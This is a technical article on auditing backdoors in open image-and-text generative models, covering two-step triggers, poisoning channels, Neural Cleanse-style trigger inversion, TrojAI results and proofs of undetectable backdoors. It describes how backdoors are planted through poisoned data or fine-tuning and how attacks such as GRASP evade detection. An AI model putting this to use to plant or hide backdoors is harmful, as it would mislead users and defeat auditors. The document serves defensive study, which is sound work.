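# Trigger inversion as a backdoor audit for models that generate both images and text

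## Backdoors in open generative models and the task of auditing them

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that somebody has planted in it and that appears only when a chosen cue is present. Trigger inversion is one way to look for a backdoor. An auditor who does not know the cue runs an optimisation on the model to reconstruct an input change that would have the same effect. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign one label to a picture. Open generative models, whose weights anyone can download and run, are harder to audit because they produce a picture or a passage of text, and in some recent models a picture followed by text.

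Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) built an example of that last kind in *Token by Token, Compromised*. When a user asks a downloaded model for a "cool" picture of an ordinary scene, the picture shows smoking, which the user did not ask for, and the text after it includes wording the attacker chose in advance. In another version, the trigger word is "tasty", the picture has McDonald's branding, and the text includes a link to an invented website. The attacker has trained the model to associate the word with the altered picture, and the altered picture with the planted text. The second association works because the model's input includes the finished picture when it generates the text.

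The cue is the *trigger*. In this example it is a word, but in other attacks it is a single odd character, a pattern in an image or a depicted object. The *target* is the output the attacker wants, and this example has two, a smoking scene and a text. A *two-step backdoor* runs from a text trigger through a generated image to a text. Its *first link* is the learned association from the trigger to the altered image, and its *second link* is the learned association from the altered image to the attacker's text.

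*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the target appears. For a backdoored classifier, anybody can measure it by counting labels, but for an image generator someone has to judge whether each picture contains the target. Braun and colleagues used a classifier built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to do this, and it was right more than 99% of the time on samples they checked by hand. They ran 1,000 prompts twice, once as written and once with the trigger inserted, and counted a joint success only if the picture contained the visual target and the text contained the planted keyword. Measuring the rate this way requires knowing both the trigger and the target. Experimenters know them because they planted them, but an auditor doesn't and so cannot compute the main number reported in the attack literature.

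Ordinary benchmarks don't help much, because they measure the quality of outputs on ordinary inputs, and a competent attacker trains the model to keep those outputs unchanged. Adding the "cool" backdoor to Liquid, the seven-billion-parameter model in the example, changed its Fréchet Inception Distance (a statistical distance between generated pictures and a reference set, where lower is better) only from 14.00 to 14.06. Its score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 79.26 to 75.59. But the score also fell, to 77.33, when the same team fine-tuned Liquid on clean data alone with a somewhat different training recipe. The remaining gap of about two points is too small to show that a model has a backdoor, especially to a downloader who never saw the original's scores. The target did not appear for any of the prompts without the trigger.

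Sampling from the model without a prompt and reading the outputs is also a weak audit, at least for language models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model with a backdoor tied to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. By contrast, testers will eventually type a trigger like "cool". They would then see one smoking scene among many pictures and probably attribute it to a quirk of the training data, though this is a guess about how testers would react.

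### How a poisoned model reaches its users

An attacker can work through the training data alone, which is *data poisoning*, or control the training itself, which is *model poisoning*.

Attackers can plant a backdoor through training data because developers train image-text models on material scraped from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. A dataset such as LAION-400M is a list of image addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on it downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve any image from those addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60, or between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets for $1,000. At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets have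 since adopted the team's recommended integrity check, a cryptographic hash for each image.

Buying expired domains seems to let an attacker plant only the first link of a two-step backdoor, because the buyer controls the image at each address but not its caption, which is fixed in the dataset's list. A buyer who picked addresses whose captions already contain "cool" and served smoking scenes from them could teach the model the first link. The second link needs smoking scenes paired with the planted text, which no existing caption contains, so the attacker would have to publish such pairs and wait for a scraper to collect them. Braun and colleagues assume an attacker who can place complete pairs, and they poison 1% of a fine-tuning set of about 10,000 samples (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). The $60 figure is for poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset,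 so it is not evidence that an attacker could poison 1% of a small fine-tuning set.

Model poisoning depends less on luck. The attacker takes a good open model, fine-tunes the backdoor into it and uploads the result as an ordinary checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Fine-tuning a backdoor into Liquid took about three and a half hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, training only added parameters that make up 1.15% of the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that researchers have found backdoors that persist after a downstream user fine-tunes the model again, and after additional safety training.

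People download models from strangers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the name and description of an OpenAI release and reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the main public host for open models. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them.

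In these cases, however, the harm was outside the learned weights. The fake OpenAI repository included a loader script that fetched a program for stealing credentials. The main campaign in Düzgün's scan hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and later altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model printed the command for unpacking the trojan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners handle, from poisoning its weights, which teaches the model a conditional behaviour and leaves no malicious code to find. The incidents are therefore good evidence that attackers can use this channel, but they do not indicate how many poisoned weights are distributed through it.

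### What comes out of three kinds of model

A *classifier* takes an input, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and returns one label. The auditor can read the whole list, whether it has ten labels or a thousand. In BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Because the target class is on the list, an auditor who doesn't know which label it is can try them all.

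A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture is left. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for such models, write the whole process as

$$w = \mathcal{M}(y, \epsilon),$$

where $y$ is the text, $\epsilon$ the Gaussian noise and $w$ the picture. The same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) names this randomness, together with the sheer number of dimensions in an image, as what makes diffusion backdoors a different problem from classifier backdoors. The trigger may sit in the text, in the noise or in both. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sorts of target: one fixed picture, a patch stamped on whatever picture comes out, an added object, a replaced object, and an imposed style. Only the fixed picture resembles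 a label. An added object is a property that endlessly many pictures share, and a search for it needs some way of recognising the property before it can begin.

The model in the smoking example is an *autoregressive unified model*. A *unified model* reads and generates both text and images within the same context. In the autoregressive sort, the model represents a picture as a sequence of *image tokens*, discrete codes from a fixed vocabulary, and generates them one after another as a language model generates words. Each token comes from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Write $t$ for the prompt, $v$ for the $m$ image tokens and $s$ for the $n$ text tokens that follow. Then

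$$p(v, s \mid t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(v_i \mid t, v_{<i}) \; \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(s_j \mid t, v, s_{<j}).$$

The prompt appears in both products, so in principle a trigger could act on the text directly. In a two-step backdoor the attacker's text depends mainly on $v$, in the second product, and $v$ is itself a random draw from the first. Braun and colleagues count 1,024 passes through the network per image and about 100 for an average text reply, which gives an idea of how much sampling lies between the trigger and the planted keyword. (Some unified models draw their pictures by diffusion and have no such sequence of generated codes.)

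### What the auditor has and lacks

The auditor has the model's weights and can compute its outputs, internal activations, and gradients, which show how small changes to an input change an output. The auditor may also have a few clean examples to test on, but doesn't know the trigger or the target and often has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Microsoft's scanner for language models likewise assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The company reports good results on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and has not yet explored multimodal models. Both limits apply to a backdoor that makes a multimodal model generate a smoking scene that differs each time.

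It is hard to tell from published research how much the lack of a clean reference copy weakens an audit. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that can use a clean copy but does not require one. On 22 language-model checkpoints, it rated four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. If only "backdoored" counts as a detection, the scanner caught four of the five with no false alarms, but the "suspicious" rating did not distinguish the fifth from the clean checkpoints. These checkpoints were also used during development, so the results may overstate the scanner's accuracy. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and never runs the suspect model. In two small language models, a statistic computed on the weights ranked a token of the true trigger first in the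 whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It recovered 0 of 16 when the attacker knew which layers the statistic covers and kept the backdoor out of them.

NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. For example, a model may connect "cool" with cigarettes because old advertisements did. Every detection method therefore relies on an assumption, such as that the planted association is the strongest one in the data, or that the trigger is small and always looks the same. The method fails when its assumption is false.

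*Model-level detection* checks whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor, ideally before anyone deploys it. *Input-level detection* checks whether a single prompt activates a backdoor, and it can run while the model is in service. Trigger inversion is a model-level method, and a successful search also yields a candidate trigger that the auditor can test. Not all papers use the terms this way. Lin and colleagues define a model-level defence as one that removes the backdoor from the model, and their input-level class includes methods that screen whole models.

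Braun and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker changes only the training data and "white-box" when the attacker controls training. From here on, we call these data poisoning and model poisoning, and use the box terms only for the auditor's access. In a *white-box audit*, the auditor has the model's weights and gradients, while in a *black-box audit* the auditor has only its outputs. An auditor can therefore run a white-box audit on a model that was attacked through data poisoning.

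"Inversion" also has several meanings. Prompt inversion recovers the prompt behind a given picture. NIST lists one such tool, PromptStealer, among the ways of stealing prompts that their writers regard as trade secrets. Textual inversion learns a new word vector for a concept from a few example pictures, so that a user can ask for pictures of, say, their own dog. Model inversion, a privacy attack, reconstructs typical members of a class from a classifier's training data. These techniques share some optimisation methods with trigger inversion, but prompt inversion and textual inversion both start from pictures already in hand. An auditor who had one of the attacker's smoking scenes, and recognised it as the backdoor's output, could search for the trigger "cool" with something close to prompt inversion. *Target inversion* reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, in an attempt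 to obtain that missing example first.

An auditor who doesn't know a classifier backdoor's target can try each label in turn. For each label, the auditor searches for the smallest input change that makes the classifier assign that label to every input, and a label that needs an unusually small change is suspect. With a two-step backdoor, there is no list of targets to try at either step. The altered image can be any of countless pictures that share one property, the text is one string out of more than anyone could try, and the trigger affects that text through about a thousand sampled image tokens. Braun and colleagues leave open whether existing detection methods extend to models of this kind. It is also unclear what could replace the fixed label when the output is first an image and then a text.

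## How trigger inversion finds a backdoor in an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea of trying every label into a working audit. The auditor needs the trained model, some correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to run one search per label.

Suppose a classifier recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. To make it label every picture "stop sign", an auditor would normally have to alter a large part of each picture, because the same change has to work on the 42 other kinds of sign. But if a backdoor makes the model label any picture with a small white square in the corner "stop sign", the smallest change that works can be no larger than that square. A label that needs an unusually small change is therefore suspect.

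### The search for one label

The auditor describes a possible trigger with two arrays. The *pattern* $\Delta$ holds the colours of the trigger, and the *mask* $m$ sets how strongly the trigger covers each pixel. To apply the trigger to an image $x$, the auditor mixes the two at every pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

The pattern completely replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. Real attackers had used only these two values. The auditor also allows values in between so that the result changes smoothly with the mask and the search can follow a gradient.

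For a label $y_t$, the auditor then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\, |m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

Here $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is the image with the trigger applied, $f$ is the classifier, and $X$ is the set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the altered image a high probability of belonging to $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of covered pixels. The optimization changes only the mask and pattern, not the model's weights.

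A bigger trigger makes the model output $y_t$ more easily but increases the size penalty, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$ once the trigger is added. The candidate triggers for all labels therefore work about equally well, and the auditor can compare them by size alone.

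### Comparing the labels

After searching once per label, the auditor has a list of mask sizes and looks for one that is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues measure this with the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of the sizes, compute each size's distance from that median, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of label $t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{\big|\,|m_t| - \operatorname{median}_i |m_i|\,\big|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

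The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The auditor flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask is not suspicious.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels with mask sizes 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 20. The median is 100. The distances from it are 5, 2, 2, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 80, and their median is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of about 5.2. The last label scores 80 / 5.2, or about 15, so the auditor flags it. The label with size 110 scores 1.9, but the auditor would ignore it at any score because its mask is larger than the median. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would have scored only about 2.8, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

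The comparison also works only if most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels in the example had backdoors with masks of size 20, the median would fall to about 60, halfway between the two groups, and each infected label would score about 0.7.

A threshold of 2 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence about a single label, but an audit tests many labels at once. If mask sizes were normally distributed, a clean model with 43 labels would have at least one mask small enough to be flagged about 63% of the time. None of the clean models Wang and colleagues tested had one, so very small masks are apparently rarer than they would be under a normal distribution.

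### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four of the backdoored models with the BadNets method, using a white square that covers about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two came from an earlier team's Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Those triggers cover 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The search also found the correct target label every time, though in two models it flagged clean labels as well.

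| Model | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

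The recovered trigger can differ from the one the attacker planted, because the search looks for the smallest change to the image that activates the backdoor. In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan Attack models, it was in a different place and less than a sixth of the size, but activated the backdoor just as well.

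The recovered trigger can be an imperfect copy of the attacker's, which matters when somebody tries to repair the model. Trojan Square used the recovered trigger to find the neurons behind the backdoor and switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to give correct labels despite the recovered trigger reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%. An imperfect copy is good enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists, but testing a repair against that copy does not prove that the repair has worked.

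The search time grows with the number of labels. The full search on YouTube Face took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, at 14.6 seconds per label, and the team estimated up to 17 days for the largest models. They found that the infected label moves near the top of the ranking within about a dozen steps, so they stopped early and finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and gave almost the same anomaly index.

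### Six assumptions

The method relies on six assumptions:

1. There is a finite list of outputs to try. Image-text models with an open vocabulary have no such list, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, point out.
2. Each trigger leads to one fixed output, whatever the rest of the input contains.
3. The trigger is in the same input that the auditor optimises. A search over pixels cannot recover a trigger word.
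4. A usable gradient runs from the output back to that input, so that the auditor can improve a poor guess step by step.
5. The trigger is small or simple, so that a penalty on size steers the search towards it.
6. Clean models have no triggers that are equally small.

Image classifiers satisfy the first assumption by design. Attackers can violate several of the others in image classifiers, and the sixth can fail even when nobody has attacked the model.

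Wang and colleagues tested the fifth assumption by enlarging the white square on traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the mask for the infected label was as large as the masks for clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold. The limit varied by model. The method detected triggers covering 39% of the image with the 1,283 labels of YouTube Face, but only up to 18% with the ten digits of MNIST. People can easily see a trigger that large in a photograph, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

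An attacker can defeat the outlier test without making any trigger large by planting many backdoors at once. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The statistical comparison failed, but the searches still recovered the right trigger for every infected label, so an auditor could have recognised the triggers by looking at them.

### Backdoors that depend on the input

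Some backdoors work only on certain classes. A sticker might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but have no effect on any other sign. This breaks the second assumption, because the same trigger no longer leads to the same output on every image. A search for a trigger that converts all images will therefore miss the shortcut.

Wang and colleagues fix this by searching each pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class. They report that this worked in a very small test, on a backdoor between one pair of digits in MNIST. The search is also slow. YouTube Face has about 1.6 million ordered pairs of labels, so at 14.6 seconds per pair the search would take around 278 days. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation, but leave its evaluation to later work.

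Later teams made the search much faster. Many of them worked in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called K-Arm that switches between labels instead of finishing the search for one before starting the next. It favours labels whose triggers are small or shrinking fast, with some randomness so that it doesn't abandon the right label too soon. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS.

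The saving mattered even more for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Their possible outputs are finite, but the auditor has to consider a victim object, a target class and many possible boxes around objects. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed 10 minutes. A method called ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by first choosing likely pairs of classes and then concentrating on the boxes that responded most, which let it skip most of the search. It averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted classifier methods.

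An input-specific trigger is harder to recover because it changes each image differently. The auditor's search uses one mask and one pattern for all images, so it cannot represent such a trigger. FeatureRE and UNICORN, described below, partly address this by searching for a rule for altering images rather than for a fixed patch. However, their published results cover particular families of attack and do not show that either method can recover arbitrary input-specific triggers.

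Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe a backdoor with no planted trigger. The attacker trains the model to misclassify one or a few particular images and classify all others normally. Detectors that reconstruct a trigger fail on this attack because there is none to reconstruct. The team propose a separate detection method for it.

### Triggers that are not patches

An attacker can also use a photographic filter or a slight warping of the whole picture as the trigger. Such a change may alter every pixel, so a penalty on mask size steers the search away from such triggers. The change may still have a simple effect inside the network. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, before choosing a label, and a trigger that covers the whole image can shift those numbers in a consistent way.

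FeatureRE looks for this consistency. Its developers observed that the features responsible for a backdoor lie on a hyperplane (a flat region of the feature space defined by one linear equation) orthogonal to the features of ordinary images. The search therefore constrains both the altered image and its features. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% across several datasets and attacks, including BadNets and the warping attack WaNet. Repair with the recovered trigger reduced the attack success rate to 0.26%.

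UNICORN also searches for the representation in which the trigger is applied. A filter that is complicated in pixels may be a simple substitution in another representation, such as the image's frequencies. The auditor therefore jointly optimises a mask, a pattern, and a function that converts the image into the representation where the substitution takes place. Across eight attacks, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60%. This figure measures how well the triggers worked on backdoored models. It is not a detection rate, which would also require knowing how often the same search finds an equally effective trigger in a clean model.

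Both methods keep a modified form of the fifth assumption. The trigger no longer has to be small in pixels, but it must still be simple in some space that the auditor can search.

An attacker can also break the fourth assumption. A team at Indiana University Bloomington found that ordinary backdoored models respond to inputs near the trigger in a way that helps a gradient search reach it. Their attack, GRASP, changes the model's response near the trigger to remove this help. In their experiments, it evaded gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective. So although a recovered trigger is good evidence of a shortcut, a failed search may only mean that the attacker designed the backdoor to evade it.

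### Triggers in clean models

A clean classifier can learn shortcuts, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. When such a feature is strong enough to move every image of one class into another, inversion can recover it as a small, effective trigger even though nobody planted it. These *natural triggers* violate the sixth assumption and cause false alarms.

Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a search has found a trigger that turns class A into class B. Ex-Ray uses clean images to find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping the activations of those neurons swaps the labels in both directions. It then does the same for images of class A with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger only reproduces the ordinary difference between A and B, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural.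 Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, that of ABS by 17% to 41%, and that of a third scanner by 2% to 15%. Ex-Ray seems vulnerable to an attacker who deliberately uses the natural difference as the trigger, because it would then dismiss a real backdoor.

The TrojAI evaluators looked for signs of how common natural triggers are. In most of the early rounds, at least half of the competing teams wrongly classified between 4% and 14% of the clean models as backdoored. In some rounds, the misclassified models had received more adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images to make a model more robust) than other clean models. The evaluators treated the misclassified models only as candidates for natural vulnerabilities, since the detectors could also have failed for other reasons.

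A further experiment tested the sixth assumption more directly. The evaluators optimised patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and compared how often the patches changed the label. Large patches worked on both kinds of model. Small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign's area, usually worked less well, but they had very high success rates on a group of backdoored models. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time, where the attacker had planted a trigger for the class under attack, 73% made the classifier give the sign the attacker's chosen label, so the search had found the backdoor again. Once the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the success rates on clean and backdoored models looked similar.

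A high success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the trigger is also small. Even then, a threshold chosen on one family of models may not suit another. In object detectors, patches optimised on clean models can exceed a 50% success rate, while inverted triggers for real backdoors often reach only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also measures the model's confidence in each affected box.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

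TrojAI is the largest test of these methods so far. Teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The main metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially for the larger models in its later rounds. Detectors from Purdue University scored 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image-classification rounds and 0.93 to 0.96 on object detection. A team at Indiana University Bloomington also used inversion but scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same image rounds. The report lists inversion results for 17 rounds, but it defines inversion somewhat loosely.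 The list includes scores of 1.00 on agents trained by reinforcement learning, although the only detector the report describes for those rounds does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

These scores also come from easier conditions than most audits, because the teams had sets of models already marked as clean or backdoored. Some teams used these models to train a second classifier that decides whether a recovered trigger looks suspicious. SRI International's TopoTrigger, for example, searches for several different triggers made of few connected pieces, then passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to the trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Someone who has downloaded one unfamiliar checkpoint rarely has hundreds of comparable models to learn from. Reese and colleagues say that most teams adapted their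 methods to work with less data, but warn that detectors easily overfit to the details of one round and that a detector built for images often fails on language.

Attackers can weaken a backdoor to make it less conspicuous. The evaluators tested a range of existing detectors on language models whose triggers worked less often than the competition required. On question-answering models, the median loss in AUC was less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, four detectors scored 1.00 on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score on one test set may not hold when backdoors are weaker.

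The general limits of inversion listed in the report include the computation it requires, triggers that look like ordinary data, and multiple triggers for the same label. Wang and colleagues had already encountered multiple triggers when they planted nine white squares in different positions, each of which made the classifier predict the same traffic sign. A single run found and repaired only one trigger. After three rounds of searching and retraining, every trigger's success rate was below 5%. An auditor who finds one trigger should therefore search again.

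### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches cannot find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if certain problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. They gave two constructions with different guarantees.

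One backdoor construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, then activates the backdoor by encoding a valid signature in small changes to an input. An auditor who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover an auditor who can read the weights, who might notice the added check. But even that auditor could not reconstruct a working trigger by optimisation, because that would require forging a signature. The signature also depends on the input, so there is no common mask and pattern to recover.

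The other construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who has the full model and its training data, but it works only for simple kinds of model. In one of them, *random Fourier features*, the first stage computes random functions of the input and only the final stage learns from data. The attacker draws the random numbers that define these functions from a secretly altered distribution. Telling this distribution from the standard one would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. A similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random weights assumes that it is hard to find a sparse direction hidden in noisy data.

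The proofs rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor. But neither construction describes ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, which Braun and colleagues used for their two-step backdoor, so the proofs do not show that this method produces an undetectable one.

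## A backdoor that passes through a generated image

An attacker can build a two-step backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. Braun and colleagues call this the Token by Token Backdoor Attack. In its data-poisoning version, some training examples pair prompts containing the word "proud" with pictures that include a rainbow flag. Others pair such pictures with text containing the attacker's wording. No example pairs a "proud" prompt with the planted text. The model learns the two links separately, and they connect only when someone uses the model.

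### How a picture returns to the input

The links can join because a unified model takes its own pictures as input. The clearest example is *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which adds 8,192 entries for pictures to the vocabulary of an existing language model, Gemma 7B, which has 256,000 entries for words and pieces of words. A separate image tokenizer converts a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of codes from the new entries, and can turn codes back into pixels. The language model processes the picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. It looks them up in the same table of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network) as words, and predicts them with the same output layer.

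Suppose a user asks for a picture of a street and some text to go with it. The model generates an opening marker, then the 1,024 image tokens, then a closing marker. Those tokens stay in the context while the model generates the text. If the user had uploaded a picture instead, the tokenizer would have put the same kind of tokens in the context. An association the model learned from supplied pictures can therefore carry over to pictures it generates.

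Wu and colleagues trained Liquid mainly to generate pictures from captions, but reversed 20% of the pairs so that it also learned to generate captions from pictures. They found that the two tasks help each other. For example, adding ten million picture-generation examples to the training data raised Liquid's score on VQAv2, a test of answering questions about pictures, from 60.7 to 64.5. Because ordinary training already teaches Liquid both abilities, the attack only has to add one harmful association in each direction.

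Janus-Pro, the other model in the main experiments, encodes pictures one way to generate them and another way to understand them. Presumably, a generated picture must be encoded again for understanding before it can influence the text. The attack also works on Janus-Pro, so it doesn't require a shared vocabulary, as long as the finished picture is fed back into the model in some form.

### How often it works

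Braun and colleagues drew the 1,000 prompts for each scenario from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts for image generators. They counted a joint success only when their Gemini-based classifier detected the visual target and the text contained the planted keyword. The table gives the rates, in per cent, with the trigger present. They come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, whose figures differ from those in the first version.

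| Trigger and visual target | Poisoning | Liquid: picture | Liquid: text | Liquid: joint | Janus-Pro: picture | Janus-Pro: text | Janus-Pro: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "proud", rainbow flag | data | 58.8 | 79.2 | 48.4 | 91.0 | 98.9 | 90.3 |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | data | 59.4 | 94.8 | 57.2 | 78.9 | 99.8 | 78.8 |
| "smart", pear logo | data | 32.8 | 69.6 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 32.4 | 20.3 |
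| "proud", rainbow | model | 58.2 | 93.4 | 57.8 | 41.3 | 88.2 | 35.0 |
| "cool", smoking | model | 68.4 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 45.3 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| "tasty", McDonald's | model | 45.8 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 | 78.3 | 41.1 |

The joint rate ranges from about 20% to 90%. Control over training doesn't always help the attacker. With "proud", model poisoning did better than data poisoning on Liquid (57.8% against 48.4%) but much worse on Janus-Pro (35.0% against 90.3%). The weakest target on both models was the pear, the logo of an invented brand. The pear was also hard to judge, and a human rater was unsure about a third of Liquid's "smart" pictures in a separate test that planted only the first link, from word to picture.

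That test's 48,000 human ratings are a useful check on the automatic classifier. The success rates from the raters and the classifier had a correlation of 0.944, but the raters were stricter about small details. For "tasty" on Liquid, the classifier found McDonald's branding in 46.4% of the pictures, while raters clearly saw it in only 35.3%. The joint rate for that target may therefore be somewhat too high.

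Without the trigger, the reported activation rate was zero in all twelve joint tests, though zero activations in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The version with only the first link produced the target on up to 3.2% of untriggered prompts.

An attacker can make the backdoor stronger, though this also makes it somewhat easier to notice. In one series of runs with the anarchy symbol on Liquid, heavier poisoning raised the joint rate from 44.5% to 86.4%, but the backdoor then also activated on 5.7% of ordinary prompts. An attacker who wants the model to pass casual testing therefore has a reason to settle for a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who tries the right word only once may miss it.

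### When the text appears without the picture

In every row of the table, the planted text appeared more often than the altered picture. Let $V$ mean that the classifier finds the visual target in the picture, $S$ that the text contains the planted keyword, and $t^\dagger$ a prompt with the trigger. The text rate is then the sum of two parts:

$$P(S \mid t^\dagger) = P(V \mid t^\dagger)\,P(S \mid V, t^\dagger) + P(\neg V \mid t^\dagger)\,P(S \mid \neg V, t^\dagger).$$

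The product before the plus sign is the joint success rate. The product after it would be close to zero if the text depended entirely on a picture that the classifier can recognise.

For "cool" on Liquid, the classifier found smoking in 68.4% of the pictures, and the planted text followed 95% of those, which gives the joint rate of 65.1%. The text also followed 41% of the pictures where the classifier found no smoking, which adds 13.1 percentage points to the text's overall rate. For "freedom" on Liquid, the text followed 96% of the pictures with a recognised anarchy symbol and 93% of those without one. With the model-poisoned "proud" backdoor on Janus-Pro, the text was slightly more common when the classifier found no rainbow (91%) than when it found one (85%).

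Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of the target are often enough to activate the text, even when they are too weak for the classifier to detect. The human ratings support this for "freedom" on Liquid. The rater saw no sign of the anarchy symbol in only 4.3% of the pictures, and picked out its key features or was unsure in another 41%. The text rate of 94.8% is about what we would expect if any trace is enough.

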